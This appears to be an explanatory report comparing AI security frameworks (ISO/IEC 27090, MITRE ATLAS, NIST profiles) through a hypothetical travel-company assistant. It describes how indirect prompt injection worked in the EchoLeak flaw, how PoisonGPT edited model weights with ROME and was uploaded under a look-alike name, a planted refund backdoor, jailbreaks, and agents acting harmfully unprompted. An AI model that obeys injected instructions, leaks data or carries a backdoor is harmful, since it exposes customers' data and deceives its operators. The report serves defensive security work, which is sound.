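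Two hypothetical travel companies test their assistants with the same 3,000 malicious emails. The first has set a limit of three successful attacks, and three succeed. The second has set a limit of 100, and 90 succeed. Both could be certified because each has criteria, test results that meet them and a manager's signature, even though attacks succeeded 30 times as often against the second assistant. An auditor could question whether the second company's criteria fit its policy and legal duties, but the standard contains no figure to compare them with.

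ISO tries to prevent certificates from being mistaken for product labels. Every certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. ISO notes that a separate scheme for certifying AI products can take the certificate into account, but such a scheme has its own rules for evaluating the product.

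Companies' descriptions of certification can sound broader than what a certificate shows. The software company Genesys, in its document *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, says certification demonstrates that it applies the standard's controls "to ensure responsible development and use of AI systems". This fairly describes the controls' purpose, but a customer could easily read it as a claim about how the company's products behave.

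*Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (Quintino, Moura and Calegário, 2026) treats certificates and prompt injection tests separately in a method for choosing a language model for software development. A supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate counts towards "operational maturity", one of five groups of criteria, which makes up 15% of the total score. A model that fails the prompt injection test is rejected whatever its score. In a pilot with two models and 20 scenarios, a locally run model scored 7.13 out of 10 but was rejected because it followed an injected instruction. The pilot is too small to show which kind of model is safer, but it shows that a model can score well overall and still have a serious weakness.

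The hotel chain should therefore ask for more than the certificate. The scope and the statement of applicability would show whether the email assistant is covered and which controls the company has excluded. The chain would also need the attack test report, including the date and the model version, for evidence of how the assistant handles malicious emails.

### ISO/IEC 27090 on attacks against AI

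ISO/IEC 27090, ISO's most detailed treatment of attacks on AI, came out on 14 October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). Work on it began on 15 September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT's release. The standard is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI, and its stated scope is "security threats and compromises specific to artificial intelligence (AI) systems". It describes the consequences of these threats throughout a system's life and explains how to detect and mitigate them.

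ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a free guide from the security firm IsecT, reports that the standard covers at least a dozen threats. The main ones are:

| Threat | What the attacker does | Example at the travel company |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Tampers with training data or with the model | Publishes an altered copy of a free model that the company plans to adapt |
| Evasion | Crafts an input that the model misjudges | Rewords a scam until the company's AI fraud filter lets it through |
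| Membership inference | Works out whether a given record was in the training data | Learns that a particular person once complained about a trip |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs training data from the model's outputs | Recovers personal details from old customer emails |
| Model theft | Copies the model, or imitates it using its answers | Trains a rival assistant on thousands of its replies |
| Prompt injection | Gets the model to follow the attacker's instructions | Hides a command in an email |
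| Output injection | Gets the model to produce text that harms the software receiving it | Makes the assistant write a reply containing code that runs in an employee's browser |

Membership inference is possible because a model usually assigns a higher probability to text from its training data than to similar text that wasn't in it. An attacker who can obtain these probabilities can compare them to guess whether a particular text was in the training data. The guess may be wrong for any one text, but even a moderately reliable method is a problem if being in the dataset reveals something private.

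How much each threat matters depends on the business. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) rates poisoning as rare but high in impact. It rates evasion and related attacks as serious for self-driving vehicles but less important for standard business analytics. The travel company would probably start with prompt injection, since any stranger can send it an email.

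ISO/IEC 27090 gives each threat about a page, according to ISO27001security. Each entry explains the threat, what could happen if an attack succeeds, and how to detect and mitigate it. The standard also has a long list of references for readers who need more detail.

A separate clause covers how mitigations interact with the threats and with one another. This is useful because one measure can affect several attacks. If the travel company limits how many questions a single account can ask, for example, it slows model theft and makes it harder to refine an evasion attack by trial and error. A measure can also create new problems, as when detailed logs put customers' privacy at risk.

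The standard has three annexes. Annex A maps attacks to the stages of an AI system's life and to the assets at risk, so a company that rents a finished model can concentrate on the attacks that occur during use. Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks. A conventional denial-of-service attack floods a server with traffic, while an attacker might send a language model a few messages designed to make it generate extremely long answers. Annex C is about federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. This keeps the data private, but any participant could send in a poisoned update.

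According to ISO's scope statement, ISO/IEC 27090 describes how to mitigate attacks, while iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* describes a draft European standard with objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate. A company that has read ISO/IEC 27090 will know which attacks to consider but must still decide for itself when its defences are good enough.

### What ISO/IEC 27090 leaves out

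ISO27001security criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries. It says ISO largely disregards insider threats and accidents such as design flaws, bugs and power problems. It also says the standard addresses dangers to the owner of an AI system but neglects dangers to other people, such as those from criminals who use a chatbot to learn new techniques. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, posted before the standard was published, adds that harm to humanity and the natural world is underrepresented.

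The stated scope answers part of this criticism, because a power cut is not specific to AI and a criminal who asks a chatbot for help with a scam is not attacking the chatbot. ISO also narrowed the wording after the draft, which offered guidance on "security threats and failures" and could have included accidents (ISO/IEC, 2025). The published version replaces "failures" with "compromises" and covers only what is specific to AI. Accidents and wider effects on society fit better in the risk and impact assessments under ISO/IEC 42001.

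The criticism about insiders is harder to dismiss. An employee who poisons the training data carries out an AI-specific attack that falls within the scope, and may be harder to stop than an outsider because the job comes with access to the data. ISO27001security lists insider risk among the topics of a companion draft on privacy in AI systems, but that draft would not cover an insider who sabotages a model without touching personal data.

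The scope also leaves unclear whether harm to third parties counts, because it refers to the consequences of security threats without specifying for whom. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant send out passport numbers, travellers suffer most of the harm, even though the attacker targeted the company's system. A company using the standard should include that harm when it estimates how bad an attack would be.

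ISO27001security accepts that AI is difficult to standardise while it is changing so quickly, and says an ISO standard usually takes three years or more to produce. Some of the underlying material is available sooner and for free. Van der Veer (2025), in *OWASP's role in standardization*, reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, contributed the framework of its AI Exchange to ISO/IEC 27090. The *AI Exchange* guide runs to 383 pages and is updated constantly. A small company could use it to start addressing the same attacks, although it does not replace the exact wording of the standard.

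## How does MITRE ATLAS describe attacks on AI?

ATLAS, which is free to read, arranges attacks on AI by the steps an attacker takes. ISO/IEC 27090 deals with threats one at a time, but a real attack usually takes several steps. A fraudster who wants passport numbers from the travel company has to find out that the assistant exists, get a message to it, make the model obey and get the data out. The attack fails if the company blocks any of these steps.

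ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, MITRE worked with Microsoft and others on the project, which started in 2020 under a different name and became ATLAS in 2021. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, and treats the two as complementary (MITRE, 2023).

### Tactics, techniques and case studies

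Each column of the ATLAS matrix is a tactic, with its techniques listed below. Some techniques have sub-techniques. Acquire Public AI Artifacts, for example, has one for datasets and another for models. Every entry has an identifier, such as AML.T0002.001 for acquiring models, so two teams that describe an attack in different words can check whether they mean the same thing. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise.

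A technique can appear under more than one tactic. MITRE lists AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to use one of its tools, under three tactics because it can help the attacker run commands, gain permissions or reach other systems.

ATLAS also contains mitigations and case studies. A mitigation is a security concept or a type of technology that can stop a technique from succeeding. A case study breaks one attack down into steps and links each step to a technique. Many entries give the number of the matching ATT&CK entry, which helps when an attack begins with a stolen office password, which ATT&CK covers, and ends with the theft of a model.

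ATT&CK is much larger, with 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks in its release of 13 October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). That release also added techniques involving AI, so the boundary between the two catalogues is moving. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site, reports that the additions include prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents.

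### The sixteen tactics

The ATLAS data file for July 2026 (MITRE, 2026) lists 16 tactics in the order below. Fourteen have a counterpart in ATT&CK, and the other two exist only in ATLAS. The examples are hypothetical attacks on the travel company.

| | Tactic | The attacker's aim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning | Reads a blog post in which the company's engineers describe the assistant |
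| 2 | Resource Development | Make, buy or steal what the attack needs | Opens email accounts and downloads a free model to practise on |
| 3 | Initial Access | Get into the system | Sends the assistant an email with a hidden instruction |
| 4 | AI Model Access (ATLAS only) | Reach the model in some form | Exchanges messages with the assistant as a customer |
| 5 | Execution | Run malicious code | Gets the model to obey the hidden instruction |
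| 6 | Persistence | Keep a foothold | Plants text on a page that the assistant consults every day |
| 7 | Privilege Escalation | Gain more permissions | Issues a refund through the assistant, which customers cannot do themselves |
| 8 | Defense Evasion | Avoid detection | Rewords the instruction until the email filter misses it |
| 9 | Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | Has the assistant search old emails for passwords |
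| 10 | Discovery | Learn how the system works from the inside | Gets the assistant to list its tools |
| 11 | Lateral Movement | Reach other systems | Uses a password from the mailbox to enter the booking database |
| 12 | Collection | Gather useful data | Has the assistant compile a list of bookings |
| 13 | AI Attack Staging (ATLAS only) | Prepare an attack on the model | Trains a copy of the company's fraud filter and tests scams on it |
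| 14 | Command and Control | Send orders to systems already under control | Posts new instructions on a web page that the assistant keeps reading |
| 15 | Exfiltration | Take data out | Makes the assistant email the bookings to an outside address |
| 16 | Impact | Manipulate, disrupt or destroy | Triggers thousands of false refunds |

AI Model Access describes how much access the attacker has to the model. An attacker who has the weights can study the model in private and calculate which inputs will fool it. A customer of the travel company can only send emails and read the replies. MITRE also includes access through the physical world, such as standing in front of a camera whose pictures go to a model.

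AI Attack Staging includes training a substitute model, poisoning the target model or preparing inputs that cause it to make errors. In one MITRE case study, researchers at Silent Break Security wanted to get malicious emails past ProofPoint's commercial email filter. They built their own copy of the filter's model, used it to learn which emails scored well, then wrote emails that the real filter let through. MITRE warns that attackers can do some of this work offline, which makes it hard to prevent.

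ATLAS lists prompt injection under Execution, the tactic for running malicious code. A model takes instructions and data through one channel, so a line of text hidden in an email can act as a malicious program does in an ordinary intrusion. ATLAS lists jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its trained refusals, under both Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation.

An attacker doesn't have to follow the order of the columns or use all of them. Staging is the thirteenth column, but the attacker could train a copy of the fraud filter before sending the company any messages. The attack using the hidden email instruction might need only Resource Development, Initial Access, Execution, Collection and Exfiltration. A company can still work through all 16 columns, asking what an attacker could do at each stage and whether anyone would notice.

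### How the catalogue has grown

| Version | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 (June 2021) | 16 | 30 | 17 | None listed | 13 |
| 5.0.0 (autumn 2025) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 (November 2025) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| Mid-2026 | 16 | 101 | About 70 to 77 | 35 | 57 |

The figures for the first two versions come from MITRE's release notes (2021) and its *Updates* (2025). Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives the figures for version 5.1.0, citing MITRE's change log. The sixteenth tactic in that version was Lateral Movement, which MITRE created on 27 October 2025.

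Published counts for mid-2026 differ slightly. CyberDefenders gives about 101 techniques for the May release, or about 170 with sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, updated in August, lists 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, for a total of 178. The mitigation count comes from EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff. MITRE's July data file lists the 16 tactics and 101 top-level techniques.

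Much of this growth came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started with its member companies in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit the project with helping to develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. With more people writing entries, the catalogue would have grown even if attackers had done nothing new, so its growth doesn't measure how fast attacks are increasing.

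MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and names each version by year and month, so a test report should state which version the testers used. If the travel company tested its assistant against every relevant technique in autumn 2025, it should check which later additions apply before relying on that report.

### What the maturity labels mean

Until version 5.0.0, the ATLAS matrix gave techniques shown only in the laboratory the same prominence as those criminals were already using. MITRE then added a maturity label to each technique, based on the evidence that it works.

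| Label | Evidence | Example from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | It has worked in a research or academic setting | Searching journals and conference papers for details of a target's AI |
| Demonstrated | It has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system | Searching pre-print repositories for the same purpose |
| Realized | An attacker has used it in a real incident | Acquiring public AI artifacts, such as models and datasets |

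The ATLAS website has a filter for these labels, which Cunningham and Dotter say helps users prioritise emerging and mature threats. MITRE also marks which platforms a technique applies to, including predictive, generative and agentic AI. If the travel company can test only ten techniques this quarter, it could start with those marked both "Generative AI" and "Realized", and skip any that need access the assistant does not give.

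The labels are less useful for deciding which techniques to ignore. Some attackers have very likely read conference papers about a target's AI, but reading leaves no trace for the victim to report. "Feasible" means only that MITRE has no stronger evidence, which may be because the technique is rare or because it is hard to detect. "Realized", at the other end of the scale, requires only one real incident, so it could cover an attack that happened once in 2020 or one that happens every day.

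Maturity also does not measure severity. An attack labeled only feasible that could expose every passport number may deserve attention before a realized one that wastes a few euros of computing time. The label helps the company judge how plausible an attack is, but the company has to estimate the damage itself.

### PoisonGPT in the matrix

In 2023, the security company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, a free language model from the research group EleutherAI, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how they changed the model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Its answers to other questions stayed largely the same.

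They used a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a matrix of weights *W* in one layer of the model:

*W*′ = *W* + *u v*ᵀ

*u* and *v* are vectors (lists of numbers). When the layer receives an input *x*, the edit adds *u* multiplied by (*v* · *x*) to the layer's output. The number *v* · *x* measures how well *x* matches *v*. The method sets *v* so that this number is large when the model is processing "first man who landed on the moon" and close to zero for most other inputs, and sets *u* to push the answer towards Gagarin. The attacker therefore doesn't need to retrain the model or have any of its training data.

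Huynh and Hardouin then ran the original and altered models on ToxiGen, a test involving hateful language, and found a difference in accuracy of only 0.1%. This is weaker evidence that the change is hard to detect than it seems, since ToxiGen does not test knowledge of the moon landing. But their general point holds, because a standard test can reveal a false fact only if it includes a question about that fact, and the attacker chooses which fact to change.

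Finally, they uploaded the model under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h", so that a hurried developer might mistake it for the original. After they disclosed the alteration, Hugging Face disabled the page.

PromptRiskDB's *PoisonGPT*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS case study, lists seven steps under three tactics. Roughly, Resource Development covers obtaining the original model and publishing the altered one, AI Attack Staging covers editing the weights and testing the result, and Impact covers the false answers users could receive.

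Laying out the case this way shows where a security team could have acted. The attacker finishes all the preparation before the victim downloads anything, so monitoring the victim's own network would not reveal it. The company's first chance to stop the attack is when it brings the model in. It could accept models only from approved publishers and compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one the real publisher lists. These checks would catch this impostor, but they would not prove that the original was sound. Huynh and Hardouin point out that nobody could reliably trace a model's weights back to the data and method that produced them.

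The matrix also makes it easier to compare cases that look different. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI. For five days, installation software fetched it instead of the real component, exposing sensitive information from users' computers. PoisonGPT involved a false fact rather than malicious code, but both attacks relied on the file's name to get victims to fetch the wrong one, so checking where files come from helps against both.

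The ATLAS record is also more restrained than the original article, which raises the prospect of poisoned models "shaking entire democracies" and invites readers to join the waiting list for AICert, Mithril's tool for tracing where models come from. ATLAS classes PoisonGPT as an exercise, so readers can see it was a demonstration. In a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Huynh called it "mostly an educational example with little impact". He also said Mithril had been in touch with Hugging Face beforehand but hadn't mentioned that it would upload the model.

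### Where the entries come from

MITRE's *ATLAS*, an early description of the framework, lists three sources of evidence: real-world observations, demonstrations by security teams, and academic research into what is possible. Outsiders can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies through the website. MITRE has also created a rapid-response process for investigating major AI security incidents.

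A large share of the older case studies are demonstrations. MITRE labels each case an "incident" or an "exercise", and ten of the 15 cases numbered CS0003 to CS0017 are exercises. CyberDefenders nevertheless describes the case studies in general as "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals". The systems were mostly real, but the attackers were often researchers or the owner's own staff. In one case, Kaspersky's research team attacked Kaspersky's malware detector.

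Counting the cases that MITRE labels incidents or exercises is not enough to show how often criminals attack AI, because the details of each case also matter. MITRE calls the exposure of code and data at the facial recognition company Clearview AI an incident, although security researchers gained the access. In another case, one person used prompt injection to extract a secret key from MathGPT, a public website, and told its makers afterwards. MITRE labels that case an exercise.

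Some incidents involved serious crime. Two people in China tricked a government tax office's facial recognition system and collected $77 million through false invoices. In California, a man used wigs and forged driving licences to get past an automated identity check and received at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. Neither case involved a generative model.

Security companies have a commercial reason to contribute. Trend Micro announced that it had submitted its own discovery, an attack on an AI model stored in the cloud, and noted that MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020. It also supplied useful evidence, including more than 8,000 exposed stores of software, 70% of which allowed outsiders to change the contents. MITRE developed the agent techniques in version 5.0.0 with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Such companies often know the most about new attacks,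 but they are more likely to look for problems their products can solve.

The 16 companies that Cunningham and Dotter thank for their work on Secure AI include five banks and at least four security firms, but only one healthcare company. These are large organisations with their own security teams. A small charity whose chatbot is attacked may not know what happened or have time to report it. Victims of any size may also prefer to keep quiet. MITRE said in 2023 that it was working on protected and anonymous ways to report incidents, which could reduce this bias in what gets reported.

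### Limits of the catalogue

ATLAS doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. For a rough estimate, the travel company would need two numbers:

annual likelihood ≈ successful attacks in a year ÷ number of similar systems in use

ATLAS cannot show how likely an attack is, because it contains only a selection of attacks and no count of the systems that attackers could have targeted. Suppose ten companies suffered a successful email attack on their AI assistants last year. The likelihood would be about 1% if 1,000 companies ran similar assistants, but about 0.001% if a million did. More case studies would not solve this problem unless MITRE collected them systematically.

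ATLAS imposes no duties and only suggests mitigations. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) points out that organisations have to combine ATLAS with other frameworks.

Cisco's report also criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of looking ahead. This is only partly fair, because ATLAS also includes attacks that have worked only in research, which it labels "Feasible". But someone must show that an attack works before ATLAS includes it even under that label, so the first victim of a new method will find no entry for it.

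Finally, ATLAS assumes an adversary. MITRE's descriptions of all 16 tactics begin with "The adversary is". The company can use the matrix to trace an attack in which a fraudster persuades the assistant to pay a refund. But it can't look up an attacker's aims when the assistant invents a cancellation policy, or when an agent takes a harmful action that nobody told it to take, because there is no attacker.

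## How do their categories match the security risks of generative models?

The travel company's security team can now classify the hidden line in an email as an information security risk under NIST's Generative AI Profile, a prompt injection threat under ISO/IEC 27090, and an Execution technique under ATLAS. A team that keeps a separate list for each framework will do the same work three times, and may still overlook a risk that all three cover only briefly. A crosswalk, which is a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another, can help with both problems if it uses each term in only one sense.

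### A shared vocabulary for attacks

Some terms cover more than one kind of attack. "Model theft" in ISO/IEC 27090, for example, covers both copying a model's file and imitating the model. Better access controls would help against an intruder who breaks into a server to copy the file. The imitator, however, may be a paying customer who has asked 100,000 questions, so the company would need to limit questions or watch for unusual patterns.

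In NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, Vassilev and colleagues avoid this confusion by describing an attack in terms of what the attacker controls and what the attacker wants. For generative AI, the attacker might control four things:

| What the attacker controls | Example at the travel company | Attacks this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model | A customer writes to the assistant | Direct prompt injection, extraction of training data, imitation of the model |
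| Content the model reads | A stranger sends an email or edits a web page | Indirect prompt injection |
| Training data | Someone plants false text in the data used to adapt the model | Data poisoning |
| The model itself | Someone publishes an altered copy of a free model | Model poisoning |

An attacker may want to stop the system working (availability), make its output wrong (integrity) or learn something secret (privacy). For generative models, NIST adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting round the restrictions the owner has placed on the model.

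An attacker can use one method for several goals. A hidden line in an email could make an AI assistant stop replying, give a false bank account number or send out a passport number. If the team records the last case as "indirect prompt injection, privacy", a colleague can see both the method of attack and the kind of harm.

NIST wants other standards and practice guides to build on this common language. Its control overlays, described below, already refer to the taxonomy's attack identifiers, and a draft edition from November 2026 adds an index of attacks on agents. The taxonomy describes mitigations but does not require anyone to use them.

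### Seven risks in three frameworks

In the table below, "named" means a document identifies the risk and describes the attack or suggests a measure against it. "General" means a broader outcome or control would cover the risk without singling it out. The marks for ISO/IEC 42001 are based on its requirements and the titles of its controls.

| Risk | AI RMF and Generative AI Profile | ISO/IEC 42001 and 27090 | ATLAS |
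|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Named in the Profile | 42001: general. 27090: named | Named |
| Indirect prompt injection | Named in the Profile | 42001: general. 27090: named, under prompt injection | Named |
| Data poisoning | Named | 42001: general, through controls on data. 27090: named | Named |
| Extraction of training data | Named, partly as a privacy risk | 42001: general. 27090: named, as membership inference and model inversion | Named |
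| Model theft | Named | 42001: general. 27090: named | Named |
| Compromised suppliers | Named, under the value chain | 42001: general, through controls on suppliers. 27090: general, through altered models under poisoning | Named |
| Misuse by users | Named, under several risks | 42001: general, through the impact assessment. 27090: absent | General: names ways round a model's refusals, but has little on the harm that follows |

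ISO/IEC 42001 is the only document in the table that an auditor can certify a company against, and it is general in all seven rows. The documents that name the attacks, including prompt injection, are all voluntary or advisory, so none of them obliges a company to act. A company that adopted all three frameworks could still tell its customers that it had covered everything, because every row contains at least one "named".

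The first column also depends heavily on the Profile. AI RMF 1.0 mentions data poisoning and the theft of models and training data, but the Profile added prompt injection in 2024. The column will need checking again when NIST completes the successor to version 1.0.

### Indirect prompt injection: the EchoLeak flaw

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, chats and files. To exploit the flaw, an attacker only had to send an employee an email. The email was worded like ordinary instructions to a human, which got it past Microsoft's filter for malicious prompts.

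The attacker's email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot about a related subject. Copilot's search function then fetched the email along with confidential documents, and the model followed the email's instructions to put confidential details into the web address of an image. When the employee's software tried to load the image, it sent those details to the attacker without the employee having to click on anything.

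Microsoft rated the flaw as critical and fixed it on its own servers. The company said it knew of no customers harmed by such an attack.

All three frameworks list this kind of attack, but a customer would focus on different things depending on which one it used. Under the Generative AI Profile, the customer would attack its own copy of the system and record the results. These tests could have exposed the flaw if the testers had planted a hostile email and then asked Copilot normal questions. Testers who only typed attacks into the chat window would have missed it, although their report would still have mentioned prompt injection.

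EchoLeak fits two entries in ISO/IEC 27090. The attack began with prompt injection, and its second half resembles output injection because the software that received the model's answer treated an image address as harmless. A team that looked up only prompt injection might spend its whole budget on filtering incoming email and leave the model's output unchecked.

ATLAS is the most useful of the three for finding places to stop the attack, because it separates the steps. The email had to reach the material that Copilot searched, the model had to follow the instructions in it, Copilot had to have access to confidential data, and that data had to get out. But ATLAS does not distinguish between steps the customer can block and those only Microsoft can.

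A customer could restrict which files Copilot searched, and perhaps keep emails from outsiders out of those searches, but it could not retrain Copilot's model or change how Microsoft's software handled images. ISO/IEC 42001 is helpful here, even though it doesn't name the attack, because it requires a certified company to settle with its suppliers who is responsible for what. The contract should state how soon the supplier has to tell customers about such a flaw.

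### Who has to act on data poisoning?

Who can act against data poisoning depends on where the poisoned data is. The travel company can check the old emails it uses to adapt its model, but only the developer can inspect the original training data. If the assistant reads a hotel's web page, the hotel controls the text, but the travel company decided to rely on it.

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, distinguishes four groups. Providers supply the model, integrators build the search functions and tools around it, deployers put the resulting system into use, and overseers check it. The travel company is both an integrator and a deployer. The review also notes that providers change a model's weights after release and deployers change the documents it searches. The system running next week may therefore differ from the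 one an inspector examined, so a clean result from a poisoning test can soon be out of date.

The three frameworks assign the work differently:

| Framework | Who should act | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF and Profile | Any organisation that chooses to apply the outcome, with suggestions about which roles it concerns | The supplier and the customer may each leave the work to the other |
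| ISO/IEC 42001 | The certified organisation, within its stated scope | The organisation can bind a supplier only through a contract |
| ATLAS | Nobody in particular | A listed mitigation may need access that the reader does not have |

Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in the rented model's training data, so that a certain phrase makes the assistant approve any refund. ATLAS lists cleaning the training data as a mitigation, but the travel company has never seen that data. The Profile suggests contract terms that would let the company evaluate its supplier's processes, but a large supplier may refuse them. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company would then have to treat the risk another way or have a manager accept it. The refund cap would count as treatment because it limits the loss even if nobody finds the backdoor.

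If the supplier holds its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it has to manage its training data too. Both companies could still pass their audits with the backdoor in place, because each auditor examines one management system and not the whole supply chain. After its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, NIST listed the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work.

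The three frameworks also offer little guidance on recovering from poisoning. If the travel company discovers a false bank account number and restores last week's copy of its documents, that copy may contain the false number too. KPMG's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a summary of a draft NIST document, lists two measures. One is to test backups of models and datasets for poisoning. The other is to check restored components for any remaining poisoning, and confirm that they perform as expected, before declaring normal service restored.

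### Misuse by users, and NIST's draft AI 800-1

The frameworks differ most in the misuse row. ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems, but in most cases of misuse the victim is not the AI system. Suppose a user asks the travel assistant for a polite message telling travellers to confirm their card details before they can receive a refund. If the assistant writes it at the first request, the victims are the travellers who receive the message, and the user has not attacked the assistant.

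ATLAS would apply more directly if the assistant refused and the user got round the refusal with a role-play, because that is a jailbreak. NIST's taxonomy similarly defines misuse as getting past the owner's restrictions. Under that definition, a model with no restrictions could help thousands of fraudsters without anyone committing an attack. Once the user sends the message, it is ordinary phishing, which security teams would look up in ATT&CK.

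NIST's draft AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, starts from the harm that misuse could cause. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others build on, and "dual-use" means it could also help someone do serious damage. NIST released a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, and describes the document as a resource for AI developers.

The draft sets out seven objectives. The developer first works out who might misuse the model, for what purpose and with what skills, and then plans how to manage that risk. The developer also protects the weights from theft, because a thief can remove the safeguards, measures how much the model would help people who misuse it, and makes sure the risk is under control before release. Afterwards, the developer looks for signs of misuse, responds to them, and publishes information about the risk.

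The second draft puts more weight on marginal risk, meaning the harm that the model adds to what people could already do with other tools:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without the model

Suppose a fraudster working alone can send 1,000 convincing emails a month, and 2% of recipients hand over their card details. That makes 20 victims. With a model's help, the fraudster sends 10,000 emails and 3% of recipients hand over their details, which makes 300 victims, or 280 more a month. Most of the added harm comes from the larger number of emails, which would not be measured by a test that only compared how persuasive the emails were.

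AI 800-1 therefore provides a way to judge a model by what it enables people to do to others, which ATLAS and ISO/IEC 27090 lack. It is of limited use to most organisations because they are not its intended audience. The travel company, for example, cannot test whether a foundation model would help someone with weapons, and it does not control the model's weights. In October 2026, NIST still listed the document as a draft, and a plan to link its practices to NIST's catalogue of security controls was on hold for lack of resources.

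### The Cyber AI Profile

The travel company may also be a target, if fraudsters use somebody else's model to write to its staff. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers this risk. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), a voluntary framework for securing computer systems in general. CSF version 2.0 has 106 outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

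For each outcome, Megas and colleagues consider what AI changes in three situations. "Secure" covers protecting the organisation's own AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI for security work, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. The seven risks in the crosswalk fall mostly under Secure. Thwart includes protecting the targets of misuse, such as employees who receive a fake video call from their manager.

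The draft is closer to daily security work than the AI RMF is. One outcome under Govern concerns the services an organisation depends on. Under Secure, the draft advises organisations to identify which business results rely on AI, tell the relevant teams, and make sure users know how to spot the system's mistakes. For incidents, KPMG lists measures such as switching off a model's ability to act by itself, examining its logs and restoring a version the organisation has already checked. KPMG also mentions separate accounts for AI systems, which would let the travel company see whether an employee or the assistant had opened a booking.

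In many places, however, the draft's only advice is that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". This is true of four Secure entries and seven Thwart entries for the first eight outcomes. The advice is often reasonable: NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) explains that encrypting a model's weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. But some of the people who sent in more than 1,400 comments found the phrase ambiguous and thought it could obscure where AI does change the risk.

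In April 2026, NIST proposed writing instead that it had identified no AI-specific considerations for the cybersecurity programme. This is more accurate because it doesn't imply that none exist. NIST also considered a definition under which organisations would apply their safeguards to AI components, their integrations, and their "output and action channels", but preferred a shorter one in which existing security activities are sufficient. The longer wording would have been more useful against a flaw like EchoLeak, where the data left through the model's output.

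The draft also gives each outcome a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) in each of the three situations. Commenters asked how NIST had chosen these numbers. Under Thwart, for example, understanding the needs of stakeholders has priority 2, but the only advice is that standard practices apply, so readers cannot tell why it ranks above other outcomes with the same advice. NIST preferred to drop the priorities because they vary between sectors and would soon go out of date. Without them, a small company would have 106 outcomes and no suggestion about where to start.

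When NIST released the preliminary draft, it planned to follow it with an initial public draft in 2026. In mid-November, NIST's page for the project, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no later draft. Megas and colleagues also left links to the AI RMF out of the preliminary draft, deferring them to a future version because the AI RMF was under revision.

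### The control overlays

The Cyber AI Profile still describes outcomes, while NIST's control overlays are meant for the people who configure the systems. Each overlay takes controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for computer systems, and adapts them to a particular situation. According to NIST, organisations can use as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as they like.

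An annotated outline from NIST (2026) shows how the agency builds an overlay:

1. It matches the attacks and mitigations in its 2025 taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53.
2. It identifies the controls that it assumes an organisation already has.
3. It adapts the selected controls to the type of AI and the way the organisation uses it.

Least privilege is a control that gives each user or program only the access it needs. In the outline, NIST extends it to models and to the automated processes that feed them data. An engineer at the travel company could apply this directly by letting the assistant open only the booking a customer has asked about. If the assistant then tried to follow a hidden instruction to forward the last ten bookings, it could not read them.

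The outline covers predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts when a machine will fail, rather than generative models. But several of its candidate controls would suit generative models too, including accepting input only from trusted sources, filtering output, preventing data from leaving the network, and checking where a component came from. The first three correspond to separate steps in the EchoLeak attack.

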